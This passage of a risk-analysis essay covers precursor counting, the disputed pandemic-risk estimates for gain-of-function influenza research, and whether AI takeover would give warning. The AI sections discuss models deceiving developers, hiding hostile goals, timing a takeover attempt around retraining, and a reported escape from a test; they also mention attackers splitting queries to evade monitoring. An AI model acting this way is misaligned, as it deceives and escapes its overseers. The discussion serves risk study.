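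Precursor counting accounts for failures with a shared cause better than a calculation based on individual pumps, because analysts can count how often the whole feedwater function fails, whatever the cause. They cannot easily do the same for a cause that disables several functions at once. The Browns Ferry fire, for example, damaged the controls for high-pressure cooling and for the relief valves needed for low-pressure cooling. Multiplying the ordinary failure rates of those systems would have given a very small chance of losing both at the same time.

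## Estimating pandemic risk from laboratory infections

Laboratory workers have caught infections at work many times, but nobody has confirmed that such an infection with a virus deliberately made more dangerous started a pandemic. Analysts therefore can't check their risk estimates for this research against actual pandemics, as nuclear analysts could compare their precursor scores with a few core melts. They can count infections for the precursor formula, but have to model the chance that one would spread around the world.

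The dispute concerns potential pandemic pathogens, microbes likely to be both virulent in people and easily passed between them. In 2012, two teams published experiments that produced strains of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. The virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams. Selgelid (2016) recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* that supporters expected the work to improve surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared that the new strains could escape.

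### From four infections to a yearly risk

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby thought that such experiments needed a numerical risk assessment, and offered a simple one as an illustration. They began with accident reports from US laboratories that handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal controls. Between 2004 and 2010, these laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, in about 2,044 laboratory-years.

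For the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic, they turned to models of how influenza spreads. One simulation gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that the infection would escape control, and simpler models gave anything from 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two factors gives

(4 / 2,044) × (0.05 to 0.60) ≈ 0.0001 to 0.001

or a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

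Four events give a rough rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.5 percent. The mix of laboratories is a larger problem than the small number of events. The 2,044 laboratory-years include work at levels 2 and 4, because the government didn't publish level 3 separately, so the true rate for level 3 was probably higher. On the other hand, most experiments of this kind take place in level 3 laboratories with extra precautions, which may lower their rate. A second source, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work, or about one per 100 full-time worker-years.

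Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated deaths. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of seven billion people and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected, which gives 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying this range by the chance of a pandemic gives 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The original article printed a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths from a pandemic, but a published erratum has superseded it.

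Most of that thousandfold range comes from the fatality rate. The 60 percent figure is roughly the death rate among people with confirmed H5N1 infections, which may overstate the true rate if mild cases go unrecorded. If no person has ever caught a virus, researchers can't determine how deadly it would be from the distribution of death tolls in past pandemics.

### Fouchier's estimate from the same reports

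In January 2015, Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that average accident rates ignore the precautions at his facility. Staff there work in pairs, handle the virus inside airtight cabinets and are vaccinated against H5N1. After a possible exposure they take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine. Fouchier started from the same accident reports but lowered his estimate of the risk to account for each of these precautions.

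| Adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one viral infection, instead of four infections of all kinds | 4 | None of the reported infections involved a virus |
| Ten workers in the facility | 3.4 | US laboratories averaged 34 authorised people each |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 2.9 | About 65 percent efficacy in healthy adults |
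| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | About 80 percent efficacy |
| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing studies of vaccines and drugs |
| Quarantine | 100 | One household contact or none, instead of about 100 contacts |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | 2 | Assumption, citing ferret experiments |

The first five adjustments reduce the chance of an infection to one in a million per year for the whole facility. The other three reduce the chance that an infection spreads, from between 5 and 60 percent to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Multiplying the higher figure by the yearly chance of an infection gives 3 in 100 billion per year. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less often than once in 33 billion years, and pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

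The upper estimates on the two sides differ by a factor of about 40 million, although both start from the same four infections. The adjustments for better equipment, reduced shedding of virus, quarantine and lower transmissibility rest mainly on judgment and together account for a factor of 200,000. The other four adjustments use counts or clinical data and account for a factor of about 200. More years of accident reports would therefore resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

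### Which adjustments hold up

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby first objected to basing the estimate on zero viral infections. They knew of no evidence that virology laboratories have fewer accidents than bacteriology laboratories. Even if counting viral infections separately were justified, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 percent per laboratory-year. That is three times Fouchier's figure and not far below the original 0.2 percent. The correct bound would be higher, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked on bacteria.

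Lipsitch and Inglesby also found that some protections were counted twice. Many of the workers in the US reports already had vaccines and prompt treatment available, so the 0.2 percent partly measures infections that got past those protections. Quarantine has a similar problem, because the simulation behind the original estimate already assumed that officials would try to contain any infection they detected, and much of the remaining risk came from infections they missed. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated from clinical studies that vaccination and drugs together would reduce shedding enough to make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They called the factor of 10 for better equipment and training arbitrary.

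Multiplying the adjustments also assumes that the precautions fail independently. An exposure that nobody notices defeats both the drugs and the quarantine, which Fouchier credits with a combined factor of 500. Suppose that staff overlook one exposure in 20. The combined factor is then only

1 / (0.95/500 + 0.05) ≈ 19

If laboratories overlook half of all exposures, the true number is twice the recorded number. Fouchier considers unnoticed exposures unlikely because staff and electronic alarms monitor the equipment. But Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review of biosafety measures which found that investigators could not identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

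Some accidents would bypass nearly all the precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. Workers at the receiving laboratory may be unvaccinated and have no reason to enter quarantine. If the chance of a worker elsewhere becoming infected this way were only one in a million per year, and such an infection had a 5 percent chance of spreading, this route alone would carry more than 1,000 times the total risk that Fouchier calculated. An estimate as low as 3 in 100 billion is credible only if the analyst has ruled out every such route with similar confidence.

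The adjustment for transmissibility is small, but it raised a problem for the research. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less efficiently in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments had been justified as a way to learn which viruses might cause a human pandemic. They also noted that Fouchier had earlier called the new strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If ferret results are a poor guide to human transmission, both the risk and the expected benefit of the research fall.

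The original range may still be wrong for the Rotterdam facility. The facility's precautions should reduce the risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should account for them, but they left the size of the reduction to impartial assessors. Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of influenza transmission studies had produced no recorded laboratory infections, but that record is too short to help much. If six laboratories had each worked for ten years, the rule of three would exclude only infection rates above 5 percent per laboratory-year, which is 25 times the rate in dispute.

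### Many laboratories over many years

A government that funds this research needs to know the risk from all the laboratories together. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, calculated the chance of at least one escape from n laboratories in y years as

E = 1 − (1 − P)^(yn)

where P is the chance per laboratory-year that an infection reaches the community. Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, used three values of P and a period of ten years.

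| Chance of escape per laboratory-year | One laboratory | 30 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent, from US accident reports | 2 percent | 45 percent |
| 0.02 percent, Klotz's guess for a laboratory with rigorous precautions | 0.2 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 0.0001 percent, from Fouchier's calculation | 0.001 percent | 0.03 percent |

Klotz considered even the lowest figure too high. At that figure, if an escape has a 10 percent chance of causing a pandemic and the pandemic would kill 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths over the decade, or 14 a year for each laboratory. Klotz noted that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project expected to kill 14 people a year.

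But this calculation accepts only half of Fouchier's estimate, because it uses a much higher chance of spread than he does. With his highest figure, 30 in a million, the expected toll for all 30 laboratories over ten years falls from 4,200 deaths to about one. The whole difference comes from the chance of spread, which nobody has observed.

Fouchier (2015) made this objection and two others in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*. He wrote that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work, all with rigorous precautions, and that 140 million deaths was out of line with documented influenza pandemics. Replacing 30 laboratories with six would lower the expected toll by a factor of five, which is small compared with the disagreement over the chance of spread. Fouchier said Klotz had given no rationale for the 10 percent figure, but Klotz had taken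 it from the middle of several published ranges. Klotz had not explained, however, why the Rotterdam precautions would not change it.

Klotz also made a weaker complaint, that it was unclear what Fouchier meant by one infection in a million years. Klotz showed that the chance of at least one infection in that time is 63 percent, which is to be expected when the average wait is a million years. Fouchier then thought Klotz was assuming that the research would continue for a million years, and responded that he hoped to finish sooner.

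Fouchier conceded to Lipsitch and Inglesby that the factor of 10 for better equipment and training was an assumption that needed further analysis. He also conceded that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses that laboratories study, and that biosafety measures could not stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus, although the facility had separate security against that.

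*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate by Klotz, based on accidents from 2003 to 2017, of a 0.3 percent chance of a release per laboratory-year. For 14 laboratories over five years, the paper gives a 15.8 percent chance of a release into the community and about a 2.5 percent chance of a pandemic.

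These numbers don't quite fit together. Fourteen laboratories over five years make 70 laboratory-years, and

1 − (1 − 0.003)^70 ≈ 0.19

so the chance of a release should be 19 percent. A result of 15.8 percent would need a rate of about 0.245 percent per laboratory-year. The article that Cohen and colleagues cite for the estimate dates from 2012, so it can't be the source of data that run to 2017. The discrepancy is small compared with the others in this dispute, but the 15.8 percent should not be quoted as an exact result.

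Cohen and colleagues also modelled what happens after a worker becomes infected. They simulated a laboratory with 20 workers in a community of 1,000 people, and a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, one infected worker led to an outbreak of at least 50 people in 42 percent of simulations. Testing every worker once a week reduced the share to between 20 and 30 percent, depending on the accuracy of the test and how quickly infected workers were isolated. Testing five times a week reduced it to between 12 and 19 percent.

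Even in the best of these results, the chance of an outbreak falls by a factor of only 3.5, far less than the factor of 100 that Fouchier assigned to quarantine. The comparison is imperfect because his staff would enter quarantine after a known exposure, without waiting for a positive test, and the simulated virus was not influenza. But it illustrates how much a large reduction depends on finding the infection early. Cohen and colleagues claim only a relative reduction and say that the literature has not established how often such infections occur.

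### The data that the official assessment lacked

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) commissioned a much more detailed assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), the assessment suggested a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in this research across the United States would cause a pandemic, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. If three American laboratories did such work, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate would imply a 0.03 to 0.3 percent chance per year, which overlaps with Gryphon's range. Fouchier's rate would imply a chance of less than one in 10 billion per year.

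Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied the Gryphon range by eight to get a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. They doubled the range because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, then quadrupled it, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This treats foreign laboratories as no more dangerous than American ones. They describe their results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

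Gryphon's staff were more cautious about absolute numbers. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the NIH had asked for an absolute measure of risk, but missing data forced the firm to provide a relative one. A relative measure can show that one experiment is riskier than another, but not whether either is safe enough. The yearly range is therefore less certain than its endpoints may suggest.

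The most important gap was in data on human error, which Gryphon identified as the largest part of the risk. In one set of scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than an exhaust fan was to fail. The firm found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, so it took most of its rates from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Those industries have studied human error for decades, but a control-room operator works under different conditions from a scientist handling a virus and makes different mistakes.

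The United States also had no comprehensive national record of laboratory accidents and near misses, or even a reliable count of high-containment laboratories. Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a no-fault reporting system like the one for American aviation, and spending about $5 million a year on research into human error. Institutions had been reluctant to share reports because they feared bad publicity and had no common definition of a reportable incident. Better reporting would improve estimates of the infection rate and show how often staff fail to notice an exposure, but it would not directly show how a virus that has never infected anyone would spread.

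### Decisions without an agreed number

Scientists and governments had to act while these estimates were still in dispute. In January 2012, before the ferret studies appeared, 39 influenza researchers agreed to suspend similar work for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause, then ended it after about a year, when some of them argued that certain countries had met the conditions for resuming.

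The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop these experiments voluntarily. Lipsitch and Inglesby counted 18 affected projects among the more than 250 NIH-funded projects on these viruses. Surveillance and vaccine development could continue.

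The pause came close to a rule-out standard, since funding stopped before anyone had shown that such work had caused a pandemic. Some scientists wanted a risk assessment but opposed stopping research in the meantime, because of the damage to laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the possible consequences justified the delay. They also argued that the benefits of the research should be compared with those of spending the same money on safer influenza research, not with doing nothing. Fouchier considered a natural pandemic far more likely than a laboratory one, because influenza pandemics had arisen about once every 30 years. That may be true, but the laboratory risk adds to the natural one, and accepting it still requires a benefit that safer work can't provide.

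The assessment did not produce an agreed absolute estimate of the risk, which might have settled the matter. In an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned for the same review, Selgelid proposed judging each study on eight considerations, including the importance of its question, whether safer research could answer it, and how manageable the risks were. Reviewers can judge some of these without knowing the chance of a pandemic, but they need some idea of it to judge another of the eight, whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

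The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for funding decisions on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the framework covered pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", and excluded those found in nature. It set no numerical threshold for either property. The government's science office had issued guidance for such reviews in January 2017, but Ritterson and Casagrande complained that the guidance omitted the national database of accidents and near misses that the government's biosecurity advisers had recommended.

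President Trump tightened US policy in May 2025 with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order directed agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere at least until a new oversight policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy. Like the 2014 pause, the order identified the research by what it might do to a pathogen and did not specify an acceptable probability of a pandemic.

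## Whether smaller incidents come before a catastrophe

Precursors are useful as warnings only if they come before the catastrophe. In US reactors they mostly did. Minarick and Kukielka found 169 precursors for 1969 to 1979, and most of them happened before Three Mile Island. With a different technology, the catastrophe might come first.

### How many warnings to expect

Suppose that every precursor has the same chance p of becoming the catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k harmless precursors come first is

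P(k) = (1 − p)^k × p

and the mean number of harmless precursors is

(1 − p)/p

| Chance that a precursor becomes the catastrophe | Mean number of harmless ones first | Chance of none | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 | 1 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 | 10 percent | 35 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 | 50 percent | 0.1 percent |

The chance of no warning is p, the chance that the first precursor is itself the catastrophe. The mean slightly overstates how much warning to expect, because a few very long runs pull it up. When p is 1 percent, half of all sequences contain 68 or fewer harmless precursors.

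Warnings also have to leave enough time to act. Suppose a technology has ten precursors a year, each with a 1 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, and a government needs three years after the first one to pass a rule. In that time there will be about 30 more precursors, and the chance that at least one becomes a catastrophe is 26 percent. If the technology spreads and there are 50 precursors a year, the chance rises to 78 percent, even though each precursor is no more dangerous.

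### When the danger changes between incidents

Now suppose that p starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each incident, as it might if every incident involved a more capable version of the technology. The chance that the first nine are all harmless is

(1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.002) × (1 − 0.004) × … × (1 − 0.256) ≈ 0.57

So there is a 57 percent chance of seeing nine harmless incidents, yet the tenth has a 51 percent chance of being the catastrophe.

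An observer who assumed p was constant would calculate a 95 percent upper bound of 28 percent from those nine incidents, a little over half the true figure for the tenth. Better data on the past wouldn't fix this. Even if analysts knew the exact conditional probability for each of the nine, the average would be 5.7 percent, about one-ninth of the probability for the tenth.

An average of past incidents is a good forecast only if the next incident resembles them. When a technology is growing more capable, most of its record comes from weaker versions, and the average gives the oldest incident as much weight as the latest. Someone who scored the nine incidents would notice the doubling and could forecast the tenth quite well. But all nine were harmless, so their outcomes alone don't show the trend, and scoring them requires a model of how each could have ended in catastrophe, like the event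 trees for reactors.

Repairs can make the average too pessimistic. If p starts at 10 percent and investigators halve it after every incident, the catastrophe has an 81 percent chance of never happening, no matter how many incidents follow. Aviation looks more like this case. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares credit exhaustive crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. They also describe the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the next seven attempts to land on the moon succeeded.

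### Harms with and without smaller versions

Some harms vary widely in size, and the smaller ones come first mainly because they are much more common. On Wheatley and colleagues' curve for nuclear accidents, an average of about 139 smaller accidents, each costing more than $20 million, would come before one as costly as Fukushima. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a financial example, the Flash Crash of 2010, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, and automated trading probably contributed to the crash. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

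A disease outbreak can grow into a large epidemic only if R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, is above 1. If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, an outbreak may still die out by chance in its first few cases, but otherwise it keeps growing until immunity or control measures stop it. In the simplest model, the chance that one case starts a large epidemic is 18 percent when R is 1.1, 58 percent when it is 1.5 and 80 percent when it is 2.

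A virus that approached the threshold slowly would cause larger and larger clusters of cases, which would be a useful warning. A virus could also cross the threshold in one step, for instance when two influenza strains exchange genes inside the same animal, possibly without causing any clusters first. It is also uncertain whether smaller incidents would come before a pandemic caused by a laboratory escape. Lipsitch and Inglesby give a range of 5 to 60 percent for the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic. At 5 percent, an average of 19 such infections would die out before one started a pandemic, and at 60 percent, the average would be less than one.

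For influenza, the record of advance warning is poor. Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote in 2014 that nobody had ever observed people catching a pandemic strain from animals before it caused its pandemic. This is still true, but there has been no influenza pandemic since then to test it. The record is also short. Virologists first isolated a human influenza virus in 1933, and new strains have caused only three pandemics since, in 1957, 1968 and 2009. Three misses in a row are consistent with up to a 63 percent chance of spotting the strain beforehand each time, and there may have been early cases that nobody tested for. By contrast, H5N1 bird flu has infected hundreds of people since 1997 without yet causing a pandemic.

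Failures that many systems share can also happen without smaller ones first. If 1,000 hospitals use the same AI model and each copy fails independently about once in 1,000 days, there will be roughly one failure a day, which gives engineers plenty to study. Suppose instead that the copies share a flaw that an outside event triggers in all of them about once in 1,000 days. The average is still one failure a day, but the hospitals will probably see nothing for months or years and then 1,000 failures at once. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and compare reliance on a single AI model to the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, which let worms spread through the same weaknesses on huge numbers of computers.

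People planning an attack try to avoid giving any warning. If plotters escape notice 90 percent of the time, a year with no sign of a plot is almost as likely when there is one as when there isn't, so it should barely lower anyone's estimate of the danger. The plots police discover come disproportionately from careless planners, so they are a poor guide to what careful ones could do. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, applies this reasoning to someone using AI to develop a pathogen. A competent attacker would avoid AI services that monitor their users closely, or would split the questions among several accounts and models.

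### The argument that AI will give no useful warning

Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. Yudkowsky has long argued that people shouldn't count on one. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that developers have to get alignment (making an AI pursue the goals they intend) right on the "first critical try", because a mistake in aligning an AI capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to correct it.

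Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can provide "all sorts of information" beforehand, but doubts that it will apply to stronger ones. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems will first appear when they are already dangerous. One is an AI with hostile goals that behaves well to deceive its developers and gives no sign of those goals until it is nearly certain to win. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly everything) would first appear after AIs had started hiding their intentions.

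On this view, an AI takeover has a threshold, like an outbreak, and is prepared in secret, like a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real problem was misuse and that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

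A hostile AI might not wait. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* points out that developers frequently retrain and replace their models. A model that expected to lose its goals in the next round of training might make a clumsy attempt while it could. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model might overestimate its chances. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly argues that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of taking over might try anyway because it anticipated stronger rivals.

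The number of warnings before an AI takeover depends heavily on how long AIs wait to attempt one. If they act when each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, an average of nine attempts will fail before one succeeds. If they wait until the chance is 95 percent, the first attempt will succeed 95 percent of the time, with no earlier failure to serve as a warning. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance now and would have a 95 percent chance in a year. Waiting is better for it if it has more than about an 11 percent chance (0.10/0.95) of lasting the year with its goals intact. Frequent retraining could push that chance below 11 percent, but the AI might also expect its successor to share its goals, in which case retraining would give it no reason to act sooner.

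The first-try argument has also lost some support among researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Transformer thinks such optimism is premature.

Even if a smaller incident came first, it might not change anything. The 2026 essay on warning shots lists eight conditions for an effective one, including that it comes early enough, that people attribute it to AI, and that it turns them against further AI development. An AI-assisted pandemic would be sudden and shocking, but people might not attribute it to AI, since scientists still don't agree on the origin of COVID-19. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to attribute, but might instead persuade governments to buy more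 AI for defence.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of competing AI developers. In the model, a disaster hurts the leader of the race and the follower equally, so learning that it would be worse than expected doesn't favor either position. A developer that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's may even speed up, to stop the rival from getting there first. A warning would slow the race only if it led to a change in the payoffs, such as liability for the harm. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

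### The argument that failures will appear while they are small

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that organisations won't let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

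There is evidence that new technology is adopted slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In a list of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, most still relied on statistical methods decades old. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because companies could extend testing only as fast as safety allowed. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence.

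Another of their examples is less reassuring. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. The failure came to light without a catastrophe, but only after hospitals had started using the tool on patients who could die of sepsis. Organisations don't always wait for a tool to prove reliable in less critical work before they use it where lives are at risk.

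Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. Developers already test for it, and they can examine a model's internal workings, which a detective can't do with a human suspect. This is a fair answer to the claim that deception is undetectable in principle. It is a less convincing reason to expect gradual adoption to expose the problem, because a deceptive system would pass the early, low-stakes trials their argument relies on.

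Narayanan and Kapoor also place most of the risk in the use of AI, rather than its development. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central disagreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If *AI 2027* is right about this, the most dangerous system could exist before any hospital or bank had tried it. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that harm can start before release, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on use, but it was also discovered while the damage was limited, as they would predict.

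Besides slow adoption and sudden jumps, another possibility is continuous progress that speeds up sharply once AIs automate AI research. The *AI 2027* camp expects this, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the two camps wrote jointly. The example in which p doubles with each incident is continuous in this sense. Whether people get enough warning then depends on how much more capable AI becomes while they notice, understand and respond to an incident.

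### Observations that would favour one side

Years without any attempt by an AI to escape or seize power would fit both views, since the models might be harmless or might be waiting. Clumsy attempts would also fit both, because Narayanan and Kapoor could count them as failures caught early, while Yudkowsky and Soares already cite several from laboratory tests and expect a superintelligence to behave differently. The first-try argument is therefore hard to refute with incidents. This is a weakness, but it applies to claims about any harm with a threshold.

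Comparing successive models would be more informative. When researchers find a dangerous behaviour in a new model, they can test older ones for a weaker form of it. If they nearly always find one, dangerous behaviour probably develops gradually and small failures are likely to come first. If they often find none, Yudkowsky's position becomes more plausible.

Evidence on whether repairs keep working as models become more capable would also be useful. Yudkowsky predicts that problems developers have suppressed will return in more capable systems. He and Soares complain that companies retrain a model until bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. If a repair developed on a weak model kept working in much stronger ones, AI would look more like aviation, where each investigation makes the next accident less likely.

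Researchers could also try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would help if they correctly predicted which problems were coming, reproduced all of them, and found solutions that still worked at dangerous levels of capability. Solving a few predicted problems would be encouraging, but it couldn't show that researchers had predicted them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor name the speed of adoption as a key measure to watch. If hospitals, banks and power companies gave new AI systems control of critical decisions within months, without a long record in less important work, small failures would have little time to appear. According to a commenter on *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This commitment is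 unusually specific for this debate, though people could still disagree about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

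## How people and organisations misread near misses

Small failures before a catastrophe may not help people prevent it, because people may take them as a sign that the system is safe. A near collision between two airliners shows that air traffic control can let aircraft get dangerously close, but also that an alert pilot can avoid a crash. Robin Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that people can take any near miss as evidence that a threat is serious or that it is irrelevant.

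### When a near miss is bad news

A new near miss changes both numbers in the precursor formula. It raises the estimated rate of precursors and lowers the estimated probability that a precursor leads to catastrophe, since one more has ended harmlessly.

Suppose an analyst again expresses prior knowledge as past experience: *a* precursors in *b* years for the rate, and *c* catastrophes among *m* precursors for the conditional probability. The estimated rate of catastrophe is then (a/b) × (c/m). If a near miss happens straight away, the estimate becomes

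(a + 1)/b × c/(m + 1)

After a near miss, the estimated risk of catastrophe rises if m is greater than a and falls if m is smaller. A near miss therefore raises the estimate for someone who knows how dangerous such events are but not how common, and lowers it for someone who knows how common they are but not how dangerous.

For example, two people both expect a precursor every ten years and think one in ten precursors would end in catastrophe, so both expect a catastrophe once in 100 years. The first has studied many precursors at other plants (a = 2, b = 20, m = 20, c = 2). After a near miss, this person expects a catastrophe once in 70 years. The second has long experience of how often precursors occur but little idea of what could follow them (a = 20, b = 200, m = 2, c = 0.2), and now expects a catastrophe once in 143 years. Neither has made a mistake, and such differences in experience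 help explain why safety engineers and the people they warn can disagree about the same event.

Details of a near miss, such as how many barriers were left, can bring different readings of it closer together. If each barrier independently fails one time in ten when needed, an event with two barriers left had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a catastrophe, compared with 1 in 10 if only one was left.

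It also matters whether design or luck stopped the event. When a sprinkler puts out a warehouse fire, engineers can test how reliably that protection works. If the fire went out only because the warehouse happened to be empty, and it is full nine days out of ten, the probability of a catastrophe given a fire was about 90 percent. The damage may be identical in both cases, so people can't tell them apart from a record of damage.

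### Experiments on near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people notice the role of luck. Students and NASA staff and contractors read about a project manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the sun's position happened to keep the spacecraft working. In the third, the spacecraft failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but significantly differently after the failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure, so an organisation that judges managers this way will promote people whose next project may fail.

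In a second set of studies, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through conditions that might damage its wheels. Both groups saw the same failure data. The screens Dillon and Tinsley published show that the only difference was an extra paragraph about near misses for one group, which chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Somebody who doesn't know the conditional probability can reasonably find a near miss reassuring, but these participants had much less reason to, because they had the failure data in front of them.

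The way a near miss is described can change how people react to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held across different levels of real expertise. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reported a related experiment in which people with near-miss information were less likely to buy flood insurance.

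Much of this research comes from one small group, but four studies in Kirshner's (2021) *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* provide some independent support. People who thought more abstractly about the situation judged the manager of a near miss more harshly, apparently because they paid more attention to how often such projects fail. Kirshner was testing what changes the effect, so these studies extend the original experiments but do not replicate them exactly. Dolan (2019) reported similar evidence that pilots may learn the wrong lessons from close calls because they judge decisions by their outcomes.

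Behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation only slightly affected people's decisions about whether to leave, according to a 1998 study that Dillon describes. A hypothetical choice on a screen leaves out much of what people consider when facing a real storm, including what their neighbours do.

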